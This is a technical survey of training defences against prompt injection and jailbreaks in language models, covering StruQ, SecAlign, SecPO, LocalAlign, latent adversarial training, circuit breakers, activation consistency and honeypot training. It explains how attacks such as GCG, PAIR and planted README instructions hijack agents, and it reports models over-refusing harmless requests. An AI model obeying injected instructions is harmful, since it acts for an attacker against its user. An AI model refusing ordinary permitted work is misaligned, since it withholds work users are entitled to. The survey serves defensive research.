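*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks the sources of text a model receives. The developer's system prompt ranks highest, followed by the user's messages and then the results of tools such as web search. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a chatbot set up to sell cars should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but it should not agree to sell a car for a dollar.

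The OpenAI team generated training data for both situations. For instructions that fit, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed them at different ranks. They then trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For instructions that conflict, they trained it to give the answer it would have given without seeing the conflicting text, or to refuse if it couldn't proceed. For web pages and tool results, they used a simpler rule that the model should ignore every instruction.

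Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo this way improved its resistance to attacks on all the main tests, by up to 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks also rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. Explaining the hierarchy in an ordinary model's system prompt worked much less well. The fine-tuned model refused some harmless requests, mainly from two sets that the team had chosen because they resemble attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to keep working and planned "more explicit adversarial training".

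Two months earlier, *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a stricter scheme with only two ranks, prompt and data. The scheme follows the standard fix for SQL injection, in which a program passes the command and the user's input to the database separately. Sizhe Chen of UC Berkeley is first author of StruQ and of three methods that build on it (SecAlign, Meta-SecAlign and SecPO).

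StruQ separates the prompt from the data with a program that puts reserved marker tokens around each. The program also deletes any copies of these markers from the data, so an attacker cannot fake the end of the data section. StruQ then trains the model to follow only the instructions marked as the prompt. Half of the training examples are clean. In most of the rest, the data includes an instruction from an unrelated example, sometimes after a fake answer that makes the first task look finished. The target response is always the answer to the real prompt.

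StruQ cut the success rate of hand-written attacks from as high as 96% to at most 2%. Stronger attacks still worked. Against a Llama model, GCG's success rate fell only from 97% to 58%. The success rate of TAP, in which a language model writes and refines the injection, fell from 97% to 9% on Llama but only to 36% on Mistral. StruQ trains on the same simple attacks throughout, without checking where the current model is weak.

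### Teaching the model which answer to prefer

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argued that StruQ's training target was also incomplete, because making the correct response more likely may do little to make the attacker's less likely. A language model can give about 10^47 different responses just ten tokens long, whereas an image classifier with ten classes can hardly raise the probability of "cat" without lowering that of "dog". To address this, SecAlign trains the model on pairs of responses, one to prefer and one to avoid.

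This is how a pair looks, in an example from Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*:

| Part | Symbol | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input | x_clean | Prompt: give a recipe for the dish named. Data: "Omelette." |
| Injected input | x_inj | Same prompt. Data: "Omelette.", then a question about the origins of yoga |
| Preferred response | y_w | A recipe for an omelette |
| Rejected response | y_l | An account of the origins of yoga |

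The undefended model can write both responses. The developer gives it the clean input to get the recipe, and the yoga question alone to get the other answer. Nobody has to label anything, and the model doesn't need to be secure to produce good training data.

SecAlign trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that developers commonly use to fit language models to human preferences:

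```
loss(θ) = −log σ( β · [ log( π_θ(y_w | x_inj) / π_ref(y_w | x_inj) )
                      − log( π_θ(y_l | x_inj) / π_ref(y_l | x_inj) ) ] )
```

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to response y given input x, and π_ref is the same probability under a reference model, a frozen copy from before training. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls when training raises the recipe's probability, relative to the frozen copy, more than it raises the yoga answer's. A larger β keeps the model closer to the copy.

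SecAlign reduced the success rate of hand-written attacks to 0% and that of optimised attacks mostly to below 10%, at least four times lower than with StruQ. A later paper, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), extends DPO training to a hierarchy of five ranks and makes the loss depend on how serious a violation is.

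### Meta-SecAlign and the agent that said nothing

When SecAlign's developers tested it on agents, they found that it could sharply reduce a model's ability to complete ordinary tasks. AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, gives a model 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office accounts. Testers plant injections in what the tools return, and an attack succeeds if the model makes the tool call that the attacker wanted. With no attack present, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed 59.8% of the tasks before SecAlign training and 15.5% after training with every injection at the end of the data.

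The model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's input, the last instruction is often the user's request, which follows the developer's long system prompt. When asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, the model returned an empty reply. Chen and colleagues moved about half of the injections to the beginning of the data, and the completion rate rose to 84.5%. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% against the undefended model.

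They also compared sources for the training responses. Training on answers from GPT-5, a much stronger model, protected Llama less than training on its own answers. On SEP, a benchmark that tests whether models separate instructions from data, injections succeeded 36.2% of the time after training on GPT-5's answers and 4.0% after training on Llama's. A plausible reason is that part of the training went into imitating GPT-5's style instead of resisting injections.

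These results, like StruQ's, came mostly from tests with fixed attacks. Adaptive attacks later succeeded against Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time, and other published defences did similarly badly.

### SecPO's change to the reference model

The SecPO team blames part of this failure on DPO. Under certain assumptions, minimising the DPO loss is equivalent to maximising

```
reward(x_inj, y)  −  β · KL( π_θ(· | x_inj), π_undef(· | x_inj) )
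```

where π_undef is the undefended model and KL is the measure of difference that TRADES also uses. The reward favours secure responses. The second term penalises the model for moving away from what the undefended model would do with the same injected input. In DPO's usual applications that is a sensible safeguard, because the starting model is mostly good. Here the undefended model tends to obey the attacker on exactly these inputs, so the penalty pulls towards the behaviour that the reward is supposed to remove.

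Chen and colleagues asked what the ideal reference model would do. It should respond to an injected input as if the injection were absent (security), and it should respond to a clean input as the undefended model does (utility). In symbols:

```
security:   π_ideal(· | x_inj)   = π_ideal(· | x_clean)
utility:    π_ideal(· | x_clean) = π_undef(· | x_clean)
therefore:  π_ideal(· | x_inj)   = π_undef(· | x_clean)
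```

Nobody has such an ideal model, but the last line shows that the developer doesn't need one. The right-hand side requires only the undefended model and the clean input, and the developer has both, having made the injected input from the clean one. Putting this reference into the DPO loss gives secure preference optimisation (SecPO):

```
loss(θ) = −log σ( β · [ log( π_θ(y_w | x_inj) / π_undef(y_w | x_clean) )
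                      − log( π_θ(y_l | x_inj) / π_undef(y_l | x_clean) ) ] )
```

In code, the only change is to give the frozen copy the clean input.

Both losses have the form −log σ(β · (s − s_ref)), where the score s is the log-probability of the right response minus that of the injected one. The reference score s_ref is the undefended model's score, computed on the injected input for DPO and on the clean input for SecPO. On any one example, the two losses push the parameters in the same direction, with a strength proportional to σ(β · (s_ref − s)).

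Suppose β = 0.1, the value the team used, and the undefended model scores +20 on a clean input and −10 when it contains an injection.

| Score of the model in training on the injected input | Strength of push, DPO | Strength of push, SecPO |
|---|---|---|
| −10 (start of training) | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| +5 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| +20 (as good as on the clean input) | 0.05 | 0.50 |

DPO's training signal weakens once the model has improved on a bad starting point. SecPO's signal stays strong until the model prefers the right answer about as strongly as it would with no attack, and somewhat beyond. If an injection doesn't affect the undefended model, the two reference scores are equal, and so are the DPO and SecPO losses. SecPO thus puts extra weight on the examples where injections do the most damage, which a higher learning rate would not do.

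In a run on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with simple injections, DPO lowered the average log-probability of the injected responses to about −400, and SecPO lowered it to about −700. The proof that SecPO optimises the ideal objective assumes unlimited data and preferences drawn from a particular statistical model. The team acknowledges that its fixed training pairs may not satisfy that assumption, so the evidence for SecPO is mainly experimental.

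### Best of 240

A better loss does not help the model recognise attacks unlike any it has seen. SecPO therefore also searches for strong injections during training, with PAIR, a method from work on jailbreaks:

```
for each batch of clean tasks:
    choose 8 starting injections per task from templates
    repeat for 30 rounds:
        the current model answers each injected task
        a judge model scores each answer from 1 to 10 and suggests changes
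        an attacker model rewrites each injection for the next round
    keep the highest-scoring of the 240 injections for each task
    update θ with the SecPO loss on those injections
```

The score measures how far the answer went towards the injected goal. The team trains the model on the highest-scoring injection, even if it did not fully succeed. In one published example, the real task is to write a program that finds prime numbers, and the injection presents an unrelated word puzzle as a required final check.

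With 19,157 training pairs, the search involves about 4.6 million trial attacks. It is affordable because the attacker and judge are two versions of Google's Gemini Flash, cheap commercial models that can handle many requests at once. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama took 18 hours on 16 high-end GPUs. OpenAI trains its attacker by reinforcement learning instead, which the SecPO team considers almost infeasible outside the largest companies.

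The team trained its larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on the injections it had saved from the search against Llama instead of running a new search. Training took seven hours on eight GPUs. The Magika trial used a similar shortcut, since its simulated attacks always targeted one published model. Qwen's results therefore come from training on strong attacks found against a different model.

### What each part contributed

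The main tests used 1,024 SEP examples and three attacks not used in training. Genetic generates new injections from its best earlier ones, TAP searches a tree of rewrites, and PISmith uses an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Genetic and TAP get up to 800 attempts per example, and PISmith gets ten. Against an undefended model, all three succeed at least 98% of the time.

| Model | Attack | Meta-SecAlign | Stronger attacks, DPO loss | Stronger attacks, SecPO loss |
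|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Genetic, ASR@800 | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama 8B | TAP, ASR@800 | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama 8B | PISmith, ASR@10 | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 27B | Genetic, ASR@800 | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 27B | TAP, ASR@800 | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen 27B | PISmith, ASR@10 | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

Training on stronger attacks cut success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, and the new loss cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. Against Genetic and TAP, the borrowed injections helped Qwen less than the live search helped Llama, as one would expect, and the new loss made up most of the difference. The pattern was reversed against PISmith, so it is unclear from these figures how much a developer loses by reusing old attacks.

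Genetic and TAP also closely resemble PAIR, since all three use a language model to reword injections in response to feedback. Success against Genetic and TAP is therefore weaker evidence of general robustness than success against PISmith, which works differently. The scoring looks sound, because an attack counted only if nine verdicts from three judge models all agreed, and a manual check of 1,024 outputs found no false positives or false negatives.

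On AgentDojo, the Genetic attack had up to 800 attempts at each of 80 combinations of user task and attacker's goal. It succeeded on 81.3% of them against undefended Qwen, 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against SecPO. Meta-SecAlign had cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack from 26.9% to 2.2%, but it barely reduced Genetic's. Genetic succeeded against SecPO on 7 of the 80 combinations (95% confidence interval 3.6% to 17.2%) and against OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5 on 9, so the two were about equally resistant. The AgentDojo tests of Qwen also used a simple extra defence that repeats the user's request.

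SecPO's training data contained only ordinary instructions with some accompanying text, but its protection carried over to agent tasks and to instructions written on images. An attack that makes up to 1,600 attempts to hijack the model through an image succeeded 77% to 100% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and undefended Qwen, and never against SecPO. On DTaP, a collection of 1,838 fixed attacks on realistic agent tasks, the success rate was 45.9% against Meta-SecAlign and 7.6% against SecPO.

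The defended Qwen showed no noticeable loss on nine utility benchmarks covering agent tasks, instruction following, science and mathematics. The largest drop was 0.9 percentage points, on school mathematics problems. One of the nine, AgentDyn, has tasks whose next step depends on what a tool returns, so a model that ignored its data would fail them. In one task, the user asks the agent to check the rating of shoes bought that day and buy a different pair if the rating is below 4.0. The defended model found a rating of 3.2 and bought a better pair. It completed 71.7% of the AgentDyn tasks, the same as before training, but 60 tasks are too few to detect a moderate loss.

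Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 shows why utility matters in such comparisons. On DTaP, it had a lower attack success rate than SecPO, at 2.2%, but completed only 58.2% of the users' tasks under attack, compared with 74.5% for SecPO. On AgentDyn, it completed 70.0% of tasks, while GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. Chen and colleagues attribute much of that gap to excessive refusals.

The attacks that still succeed against SecPO mostly look like helpful instructions. The team examined 147 of them and found that they often present an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one, the user asks the agent to repair a programming environment, and according to a project's README file, the tests will pass only if the agent also adds some code, which uses weak cryptography. The agent made the repair and added the code. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the agent also completed the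 user's task, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

### Injections close to the real task

LocalAlign addresses this weakness differently. A typical Meta-SecAlign example might pair a question about whether a forecast is sunny, with the right answer "True", with an injected request to multiply a number, with the answer "98". These answers are so different that the model can learn to reject the injection without learning a precise boundary. Real attackers often want something closer to the right answer, such as a recommendation for Product 3 instead of Product 1.

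Gong and colleagues therefore choose harder goals for the injections instead of searching for harder wordings. They use a single call to a language model to generate an instruction that belongs to the same broad family of tasks as the user's, works on the same data, and needs a meaningfully different answer. For the forecast, the instruction might be to say whether rain is likely, and the answer would be "False". They train the model they are defending first on Meta-SecAlign's examples, then on these closer ones.

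Some generated examples are harder than others, so LocalAlign adjusts DPO's β for each. With s again standing for the log-probability of the right response minus that of the injected one:

```
z = (average s in the batch − s) / (standard deviation of s in the batch)
β = 0.1 · exp( tanh(z) )
```

A small s means the model could plausibly give the injected answer instead of the right one, and β rises. The tanh function keeps β between about 0.04 and 0.27, so a few extreme examples cannot dominate training.

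On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, hand-written attacks on questions about scientific papers succeeded 45% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 7% against LocalAlign. On InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents that use tools, the success rate fell from 13.5% to zero. When the team left out the closer examples, the rates rose to 27% and 21.5%. LocalAlign did less well on questions that require combining several documents, where attacks with forged section markers still succeeded 23% of the time.

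LocalAlign reduces utility more than the team's summary suggests. They report a drop of at most about two points compared with Meta-SecAlign, but Meta-SecAlign had already made these small models somewhat less capable. Compared with no defence, LocalAlign lowered Llama's score from 80.3% to 73.9% on a test of following instructions precisely, and Qwen's from 56.7% to 49.4% on MMLU-Pro.

SecPO is probably the stronger defence, though the two teams used different test data. PISmith succeeded 25.5% of the time against LocalAlign and 65.0% against Meta-SecAlign. In the SecPO tests on Llama, it succeeded 7.0% of the time against SecPO and 95.1% against Meta-SecAlign. SecPO's search also seems to cover some of the cases LocalAlign was designed for, in which the injection is close to the user's task, such as a request for a plausible but wrong diagnosis when the user wants a diagnosis. On 481 such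 cases from DTaP, attacks succeeded 55.1% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 12.3% against SecPO. However, SecPO's search needs hundreds of calls per example, while LocalAlign needs one. A developer could combine the two by first choosing injected goals close to the user's task and then searching for persuasive wordings.

### What the threat model leaves out

SecPO assumes an honest user, so jailbreaks and direct prompt injection are outside its scope. They are also outside the scope of Meta-SecAlign and LocalAlign. The instruction hierarchy has a broader scope because it also ranks the user below the developer.

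SecPO's threat model also excludes attackers who can read the model's parameters. The team argues that gradient-based attacks produce gibberish that a simple filter can catch. But they have published the parameters of their defended models, so an attacker can practise on a copy before targeting a company that uses one. In the team's white-box tests on Llama, using SecPO instead of DPO under the same adversarial training reduced GCG's success rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but increased the success rate of an attack that uses the model's embeddings to imitate section markers from 9.7% to 10.6%.

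The most demanding assumption is that the agent knows which text to trust. Chen and colleagues consider this clear in most cases and give an email from someone the user knows as an example of trusted text. If the agent trusts such emails, the training offers no protection against an attacker who has taken over a colleague's account. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) similarly argues that training models to respect labels makes security depend on correct labelling. If a program mistakenly labels a web page as privileged, the training will make the model give the page's instructions more weight.

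Sometimes the user wants the agent to follow instructions in the data, for example when a colleague's email lists the steps for filing an expense claim. SecPO's training data teaches the model to ignore injected instructions altogether. Its developers say that getting a model to follow only the instructions that the user's request authorises is an open problem. They also trained and tested SecPO with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. Training a reasoning version of Qwen on the saved injections with a different method cut attack success on DTaP from 48.4% to 15.5%, which is still about twice the SecPO model's rate.

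An attacker may not need to give an instruction. A false bug report, for example, can lead an agent to install a malicious package because installing it looks like the right fix. Gong and colleagues tested a simpler attack of this kind, planting false information in documents that a model consults to answer questions. The attacks succeeded 60.0% of the time against the undefended model, 57.6% against Meta-SecAlign and 52.6% against LocalAlign.

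## Training against jailbreaks by perturbing a model's internal states

In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, so the model has no trusted instruction to follow instead and usually has to refuse. The simplest training method is to collect jailbreak prompts and teach the model to refuse them, but attackers keep finding new wordings. In 2024 Mazeika and colleagues published HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and R2D2, a method that searches for new attacks during training. R2D2 runs GCG on each harmful request, then trains the model to make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely, while still answering ordinary questions.

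The search takes a great deal of computation, even though R2D2 updates its attacks only every few training steps. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, counted 2,565 forward passes through the model for a single attack. One update on a batch of examples took 26 minutes on a high-end GPU, compared with 3.2 seconds using their own method.

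### Perturbing the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues' method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), uses projected gradient descent to attack the embeddings of the request's tokens instead of the tokens themselves. If e(x) is the list of embeddings for a harmful request x, the objective is

```
attacker:   choose δ to maximise  log π_θ(y_harm | e(x) + δ),   with ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε for each token i
developer:  choose θ to minimise  − log π_θ(y_safe | e(x) + δ)
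                                  + log π_θ(y_harm | e(x) + δ)
                                  − log π_θ(y_u | x_u)
```

Here y_harm is a harmful answer, y_safe is a refusal, and (x_u, y_u) is an ordinary question with its answer. The attacker aims for one particular answer, whereas the attacker in image training usually accepts any wrong label. One training step looks like this:

```
take a harmful request x with y_safe and y_harm, and an ordinary pair (x_u, y_u)
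choose a starting δ within the budget
repeat 10 times:
    g ← gradient of log π_θ(y_harm | e(x) + δ) with respect to δ
    δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
    shorten any δ_i that is longer than ε
θ ← θ − η · gradient of the developer's loss with respect to θ
```

The second term of the developer's loss has no lower limit, because the log-probability of the harmful answer can keep falling indefinitely. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore reduce the influence of the first two terms to almost nothing once those terms pass a set value.

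On the Zephyr model, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after CAT and 40% after R2D2. The CAPO variant replaces the ordinary questions with a loss similar to DPO's, which ties the model to a frozen copy. The copy receives the request without the perturbation, much as SecPO's reference model later received the clean input. Training was unstable when the copy received the perturbed version. CAPO needed about 299 times less computation than R2D2. On Phi-3-mini, a small model, none of the three main attacks succeeded after CAPO, but the test had only 40 requests, so the true success rate could be as high as about 7%.

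### Perturbing the hidden activations

A model's later layers represent text more abstractly than its embeddings do. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, argued that fine-tuning often suppresses a harmful ability without removing it, and that attacks on these later layers would reach it more directly. If f is the part of the model before the attacked layer and g is the rest, latent adversarial training (LAT) uses

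```
attacker:   choose δ to minimise  loss( g(f(x) + δ), y_harm ),   with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε
developer:  choose θ to minimise  loss( g(f(x) + δ), y_safe )
```

In practice they attack four layers at once, each with its own budget. For a Llama model, one step is:

```
take a harmful request x with y_safe and y_harm
repeat k times:
    run the model on x, adding δ₁ … δ₄ to the activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30
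    move δ₁ … δ₄ to make y_harm more likely and y_safe less likely
    shorten any δ that exceeds its budget
update θ to make y_safe more likely and y_harm less likely, with δ₁ … δ₄ in place
update θ on an ordinary conversation, with no perturbation
```

The perturbations apply only to the request, not to the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues added both embedding and latent attacks to ordinary refusal training on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model:

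| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Training needed about nine times as much computation as refusal training alone, while R2D2 needed 6,558 times as much on Llama 2. The Llama 3 test doesn't separate the effects of the latent and embedding attacks. The team still jailbroke the model with prompts found by hand.

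### Why this might work on real text

Most perturbed embeddings correspond to no word, so nobody could type them. Xhonneux and colleagues also limit the size of the perturbation, ε, to 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding, while two perpendicular embeddings of equal length are about 1.4 times that length apart. A change this small is very unlikely to turn one word into another, and it cannot add a sentence. This budget therefore contains almost none of the attacks that the defence should stop, whereas the budget in image training does contain them, so robustness has to carry over from the perturbations to real attacks in some other way.

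Different jailbreaks may work by shifting the model's internal state in similar ways, from refusing towards complying. A gradient attack can produce that shift directly, so a model that learns to withstand the attack should also withstand many texts that cause the same shift. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the same fine-tuning without attacks did not improve robustness, so the perturbations matter. Among variants of one small model, resistance to embedding attacks closely tracked resistance to GCG, with a correlation of 0.99. However, the p-value they report is what that correlation would give with just four models.

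*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves an upper limit on the error that text attacks can cause in simplified, linear transformers. This limit falls as training allows larger perturbations to the embeddings. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related result by Fu and colleagues, in which training on suffixes of one length protects against quadratically longer ones. Doubling the suffix length in training would therefore protect against attacks roughly four times as long as before.

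The evidence against carry-over is also substantial. After CAT, PAIR still often succeeded against Phi-3-mini and Mistral. For prompt injection, Chen and colleagues got no better results from training with embedding attacks than from training with fixed text.

In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) use embedding attacks to approximate the worst case, but their results suggest that these attacks can be too weak for that. They trained a Llama model to give harmful answers a low probability. Embedding attacks broke it 51.6% of the time, compared with 78.6% for an attacker model trained to write jailbreaks. For a Qwen model, the figures were 33.1% and 74.0%. The comparison is imperfect because the test requests differed and the attacker model could also write the start of the answer. Still, a developer who tested only with embedding attacks would have greatly underestimated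 how vulnerable these models were.

*MixAT* (2025) takes the obvious middle course and trains on both real text attacks and embedding perturbations. It runs about as fast as CAT.

### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues proposed circuit breakers in 2024. This method changes the internal states behind harmful answers without simulating any attack. Let r_θ be the model's activations while it processes an answer, and r_0 the activations of a frozen copy on the same answer. At a chosen set of layers, training minimises

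```
harmful answers:    max( 0, cos(r_θ, r_0) )
ordinary answers:   ‖ r_θ − r_0 ‖²
```

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Training therefore pushes the states behind harmful answers until they are perpendicular to their original direction, and keeps ordinary states where they were. LAT teaches the model to refuse from a perturbed state, while circuit breakers try to make the harmful answer impossible to produce. Circuit breakers are appealing because every jailbreak has to lead to a harmful answer, so its wording shouldn't matter.

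Simko and colleagues point out that a model could satisfy this loss by moving its activations without making the harmful text much less likely. In their tests, the protection varied greatly between models. Circuit breakers reduced the success rate of their trained attacker from 84.9% to 47.4% against Llama, but only from 77.3% to 72.8% against Qwen. Circuit breakers also reduced Llama's score on school mathematics problems from 75.4% to 69.7%.

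### Activation consistency training

A model that falls for a jailbreak will often refuse the same request when the user makes it plainly. Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses this refusal as the training target. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) adapts ACT to models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

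Each training pair has a plain harmful request and a jailbreak that asks for the same thing. The two texts share no wording, but both end with the same few tokens, usually about six, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn. At those positions, ACT minimises

```
sum over layers ℓ and shared positions t of   ‖ h_θ(jailbreak)[ℓ, t] − h_0(plain request)[ℓ, t] ‖²
```

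where h_θ is the activation of the model in training and h_0 that of the original model. The developer computes the targets once and stores them, and each step then needs one forward and one backward pass. ACT can only copy a refusal that already exists, so it should do less for a model that answers plain harmful requests.

Shah and colleagues trained five models, each on about 100 pairs and 100 ordinary prompts. The jailbreaks came from PAIR, and the team did not search for new ones as the model changed. For comparison, they also trained models on the same pairs to reproduce the original model's whole response to the plain request, including its reasoning.

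They then trained a new attacker by reinforcement learning against each defended model. The attacker saw the model's replies and scores for its earlier attempts, and had 40 attempts at each harmful request:

| Model | Undefended | Training on whole responses | ACT | MMLU score before and after ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 83.1% → 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | 80.3% → 75.0% |
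| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | 60.9% → 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% | 69.6% → 66.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% | 75.9% → 70.1% |

These are strong results for such a small training set. However, ACT lowers scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by about 3 to 8 points, compared with at most 2.4 points for training on whole responses. The near-zero rates may also overstate ACT's robustness, because an attacker trained by reinforcement learning needs some partial successes to learn from, and a model that nearly always refuses provides few. Shah and colleagues did not test attacks that use the model's gradients.

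Further experiments suggest that ACT does better than training on whole responses because the refusal is determined before the reasoning starts. The team replaced each defended model's reasoning with reasoning from the undefended model that had concluded it should comply. Models trained with ACT still refused at least 98% of the time, while most models trained on whole responses followed the planted reasoning.

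The team also averaged the change that ACT makes to Qwen3-8B's activations. Adding enough of this average to the original model's activations made it refuse nearly all jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the defended model's activations made that model comply with most of them. These results fit the idea that many jailbreaks shift a model's internal state in a similar way, and that training can oppose the shift directly.

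ACT was much less effective against prompt injection. Trained attackers still succeeded at least 37% of the time against every model, and almost always against Gemma. A plausible reason is that the same refusal is a correct response to nearly every jailbreak, while a model that ignores an injection has to produce a different answer for each task.

### How automated judges miscount

Most of these success rates come from automated judges, because reading thousands of answers by hand takes too long. The simplest judges look for refusal phrases, and they can miss refusals. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) gave seven models 250 harmful prompts each. Their phrase-matching judge overstated Llama 3.1's failure rate because its list contained only straight apostrophes, and Llama 3.1 often wrote its refusals with curly ones. The judge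 reported failure rates of 40.8% for Llama 3.1 and 16.8% for Llama 3, but at least 49 of Llama 3.1's 102 supposed failures were refusals. A language model that judged the content of the answers put the rates at 18.4% for Llama 3.1 and 17.2% for Llama 3.

That second judge is also flawed. It counted partly harmful answers as successful attacks, and the harm rates were much lower when a non-expert checked some of its labels. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the successful attacks their judge reported were false alarms.

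In *SoK*, a systematic comparison of jailbreak attacks and defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked several judges against human labels. A language model with a simple yes-or-no prompt misestimated the overall success rate by 11.7 percentage points, and two models fine-tuned as judges were off by about 8 points. A group of models that examined each answer from several angles was off by only 0.3 points, but it used 18 times as many tokens as LlamaGuard, one of the fine-tuned judges. Typical mistakes were reacting to openings such as "sure" and misjudging harmful material inside a story. Missed harm could explain ACT's near-zero success rates, whereas false alarms would raise them.

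### Honeypot training

Simko and colleagues exploited the judges' weakness. They argued that if a defence will sometimes fail, the broken model should give a useless answer rather than a dangerous one. They call such answers honeypots, after the decoy systems that security teams set up for intruders. A honeypot answer sounds cooperative and stays on topic, but nobody could act on it. For example, an answer about illegal campaign funding recommends a quantum computer made by gluing a toaster oven to a bicycle.

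Common judges barely distinguish honeypots from truly harmful answers. HarmBench's judge flagged 96.2% of the harmful answers and 90.6% of the honeypots, and another judge, WildGuard, flagged more honeypots than harmful answers. But AI safety researchers rated the harmful answers 3.38 for practical usefulness on a scale from 0 to 4, and the honeypots 1.50. A stronger judge with instructions to look for usable detail flagged 78.2% of the harmful answers and 36.1% of the honeypots.

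The training still penalises both kinds of answer, so a refusal remains the best outcome. In the simpler version, a probability cap adds a penalty whenever an answer of either kind becomes too likely. With the default setting, that means an average probability per token above about 0.7%. A further term ranks the two:

```
−log σ( β · [ s(y_honeypot) − s(y_harm) − m ] )
```

Here s(y) is the average log-probability per token, and m is the margin by which the honeypot's score should exceed the harmful answer's. Unlike DPO, this loss has no reference model. Suppose the original model scores a honeypot at −4 and the harmful answer at −2, and training lowers the harmful answer to −3. DPO would count this as progress because the honeypot has gained a point relative to the original model, even though the harmful answer is still likelier. The loss used here compares the two scores directly, so it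 keeps favoring the honeypot until the honeypot scores higher.

The team added honeypots to both the probability cap and circuit breakers, and attacked the results with a trained attacker. The first column of results averages four judges, and the second uses only the judge of usable detail:

| Model and defence | Judged harmful, without → with honeypots | Judged usable, without → with honeypots |
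|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, probability cap | 78.6% → 59.9% | 58.1% → 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 47.4% → 54.6% | 12.7% → 20.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, probability cap | 74.0% → 53.0% | 59.5% → 39.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, circuit breakers | 72.8% → 55.1% | 44.4% → 8.3% |

Human raters confirmed the gains for Qwen. Their average usefulness score fell from 2.43 to 1.71 with the cap, and from 1.95 to 0.84 with circuit breakers. Part of the improvement with circuit breakers came from refusals, which rose from 25% to 57% of rated answers. Llama with circuit breakers got worse, possibly because the team had chosen its settings using embedding attacks.

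The honeypots must also be fairly convincing. In a separate test on Llama, when the training honeypots were obvious nonsense, every answer that HarmBench's judge labeled harmful was usable. With the most convincing honeypots, 47% of the answers labeled harmful were usable.

The attacker's reward, however, came from StrongREJECT, a judge that flags 84% of honeypots as harmful, so a useless answer could satisfy it and end the search. A person would notice that the answer was useless and try again. In a harder test, the attacker optimised a short prefix of embeddings directly on usable harmful answers. Honeypots then made three of the four defended models easier to break, and the average attack success rate for Llama with circuit breakers rose from 77% to 92%. Honeypot training therefore seems most useful against automated attacks that rely on judges that honeypots can fool.

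### Over-refusal

A model can resist every jailbreak by refusing everything, so a low attack success rate means little unless the model still answers harmless requests. Knowledge tests can miss this problem. Xhonneux and colleagues note that evaluators often use the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, in safety tests but not in knowledge tests. A model may then score well on the knowledge tests but refuse most requests in an actual chat.

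To measure over-refusal directly, they wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as HarmBench's harmful ones and checked the replies by hand. The R2D2 model refused many of them, including "Tell me a story", but accepted that request when it began with "Could you please". It also accepted harmful requests phrased this way, so it had partly learned to refuse based on style. Models trained with CAT and CAPO refused far fewer of the harmless requests, though their refusals also depended somewhat on style.

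Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests that resembled their harmful ones. The original Llama 2 model answered 97.6% of them. The rate fell to 93.6% after refusal training, 93.8% with R2D2, 94.4% with embedding attacks and 96.2% when they added latent attacks. Each method had three training runs, and standard errors were as high as 3.5 points, so these differences are too small to rank the methods.

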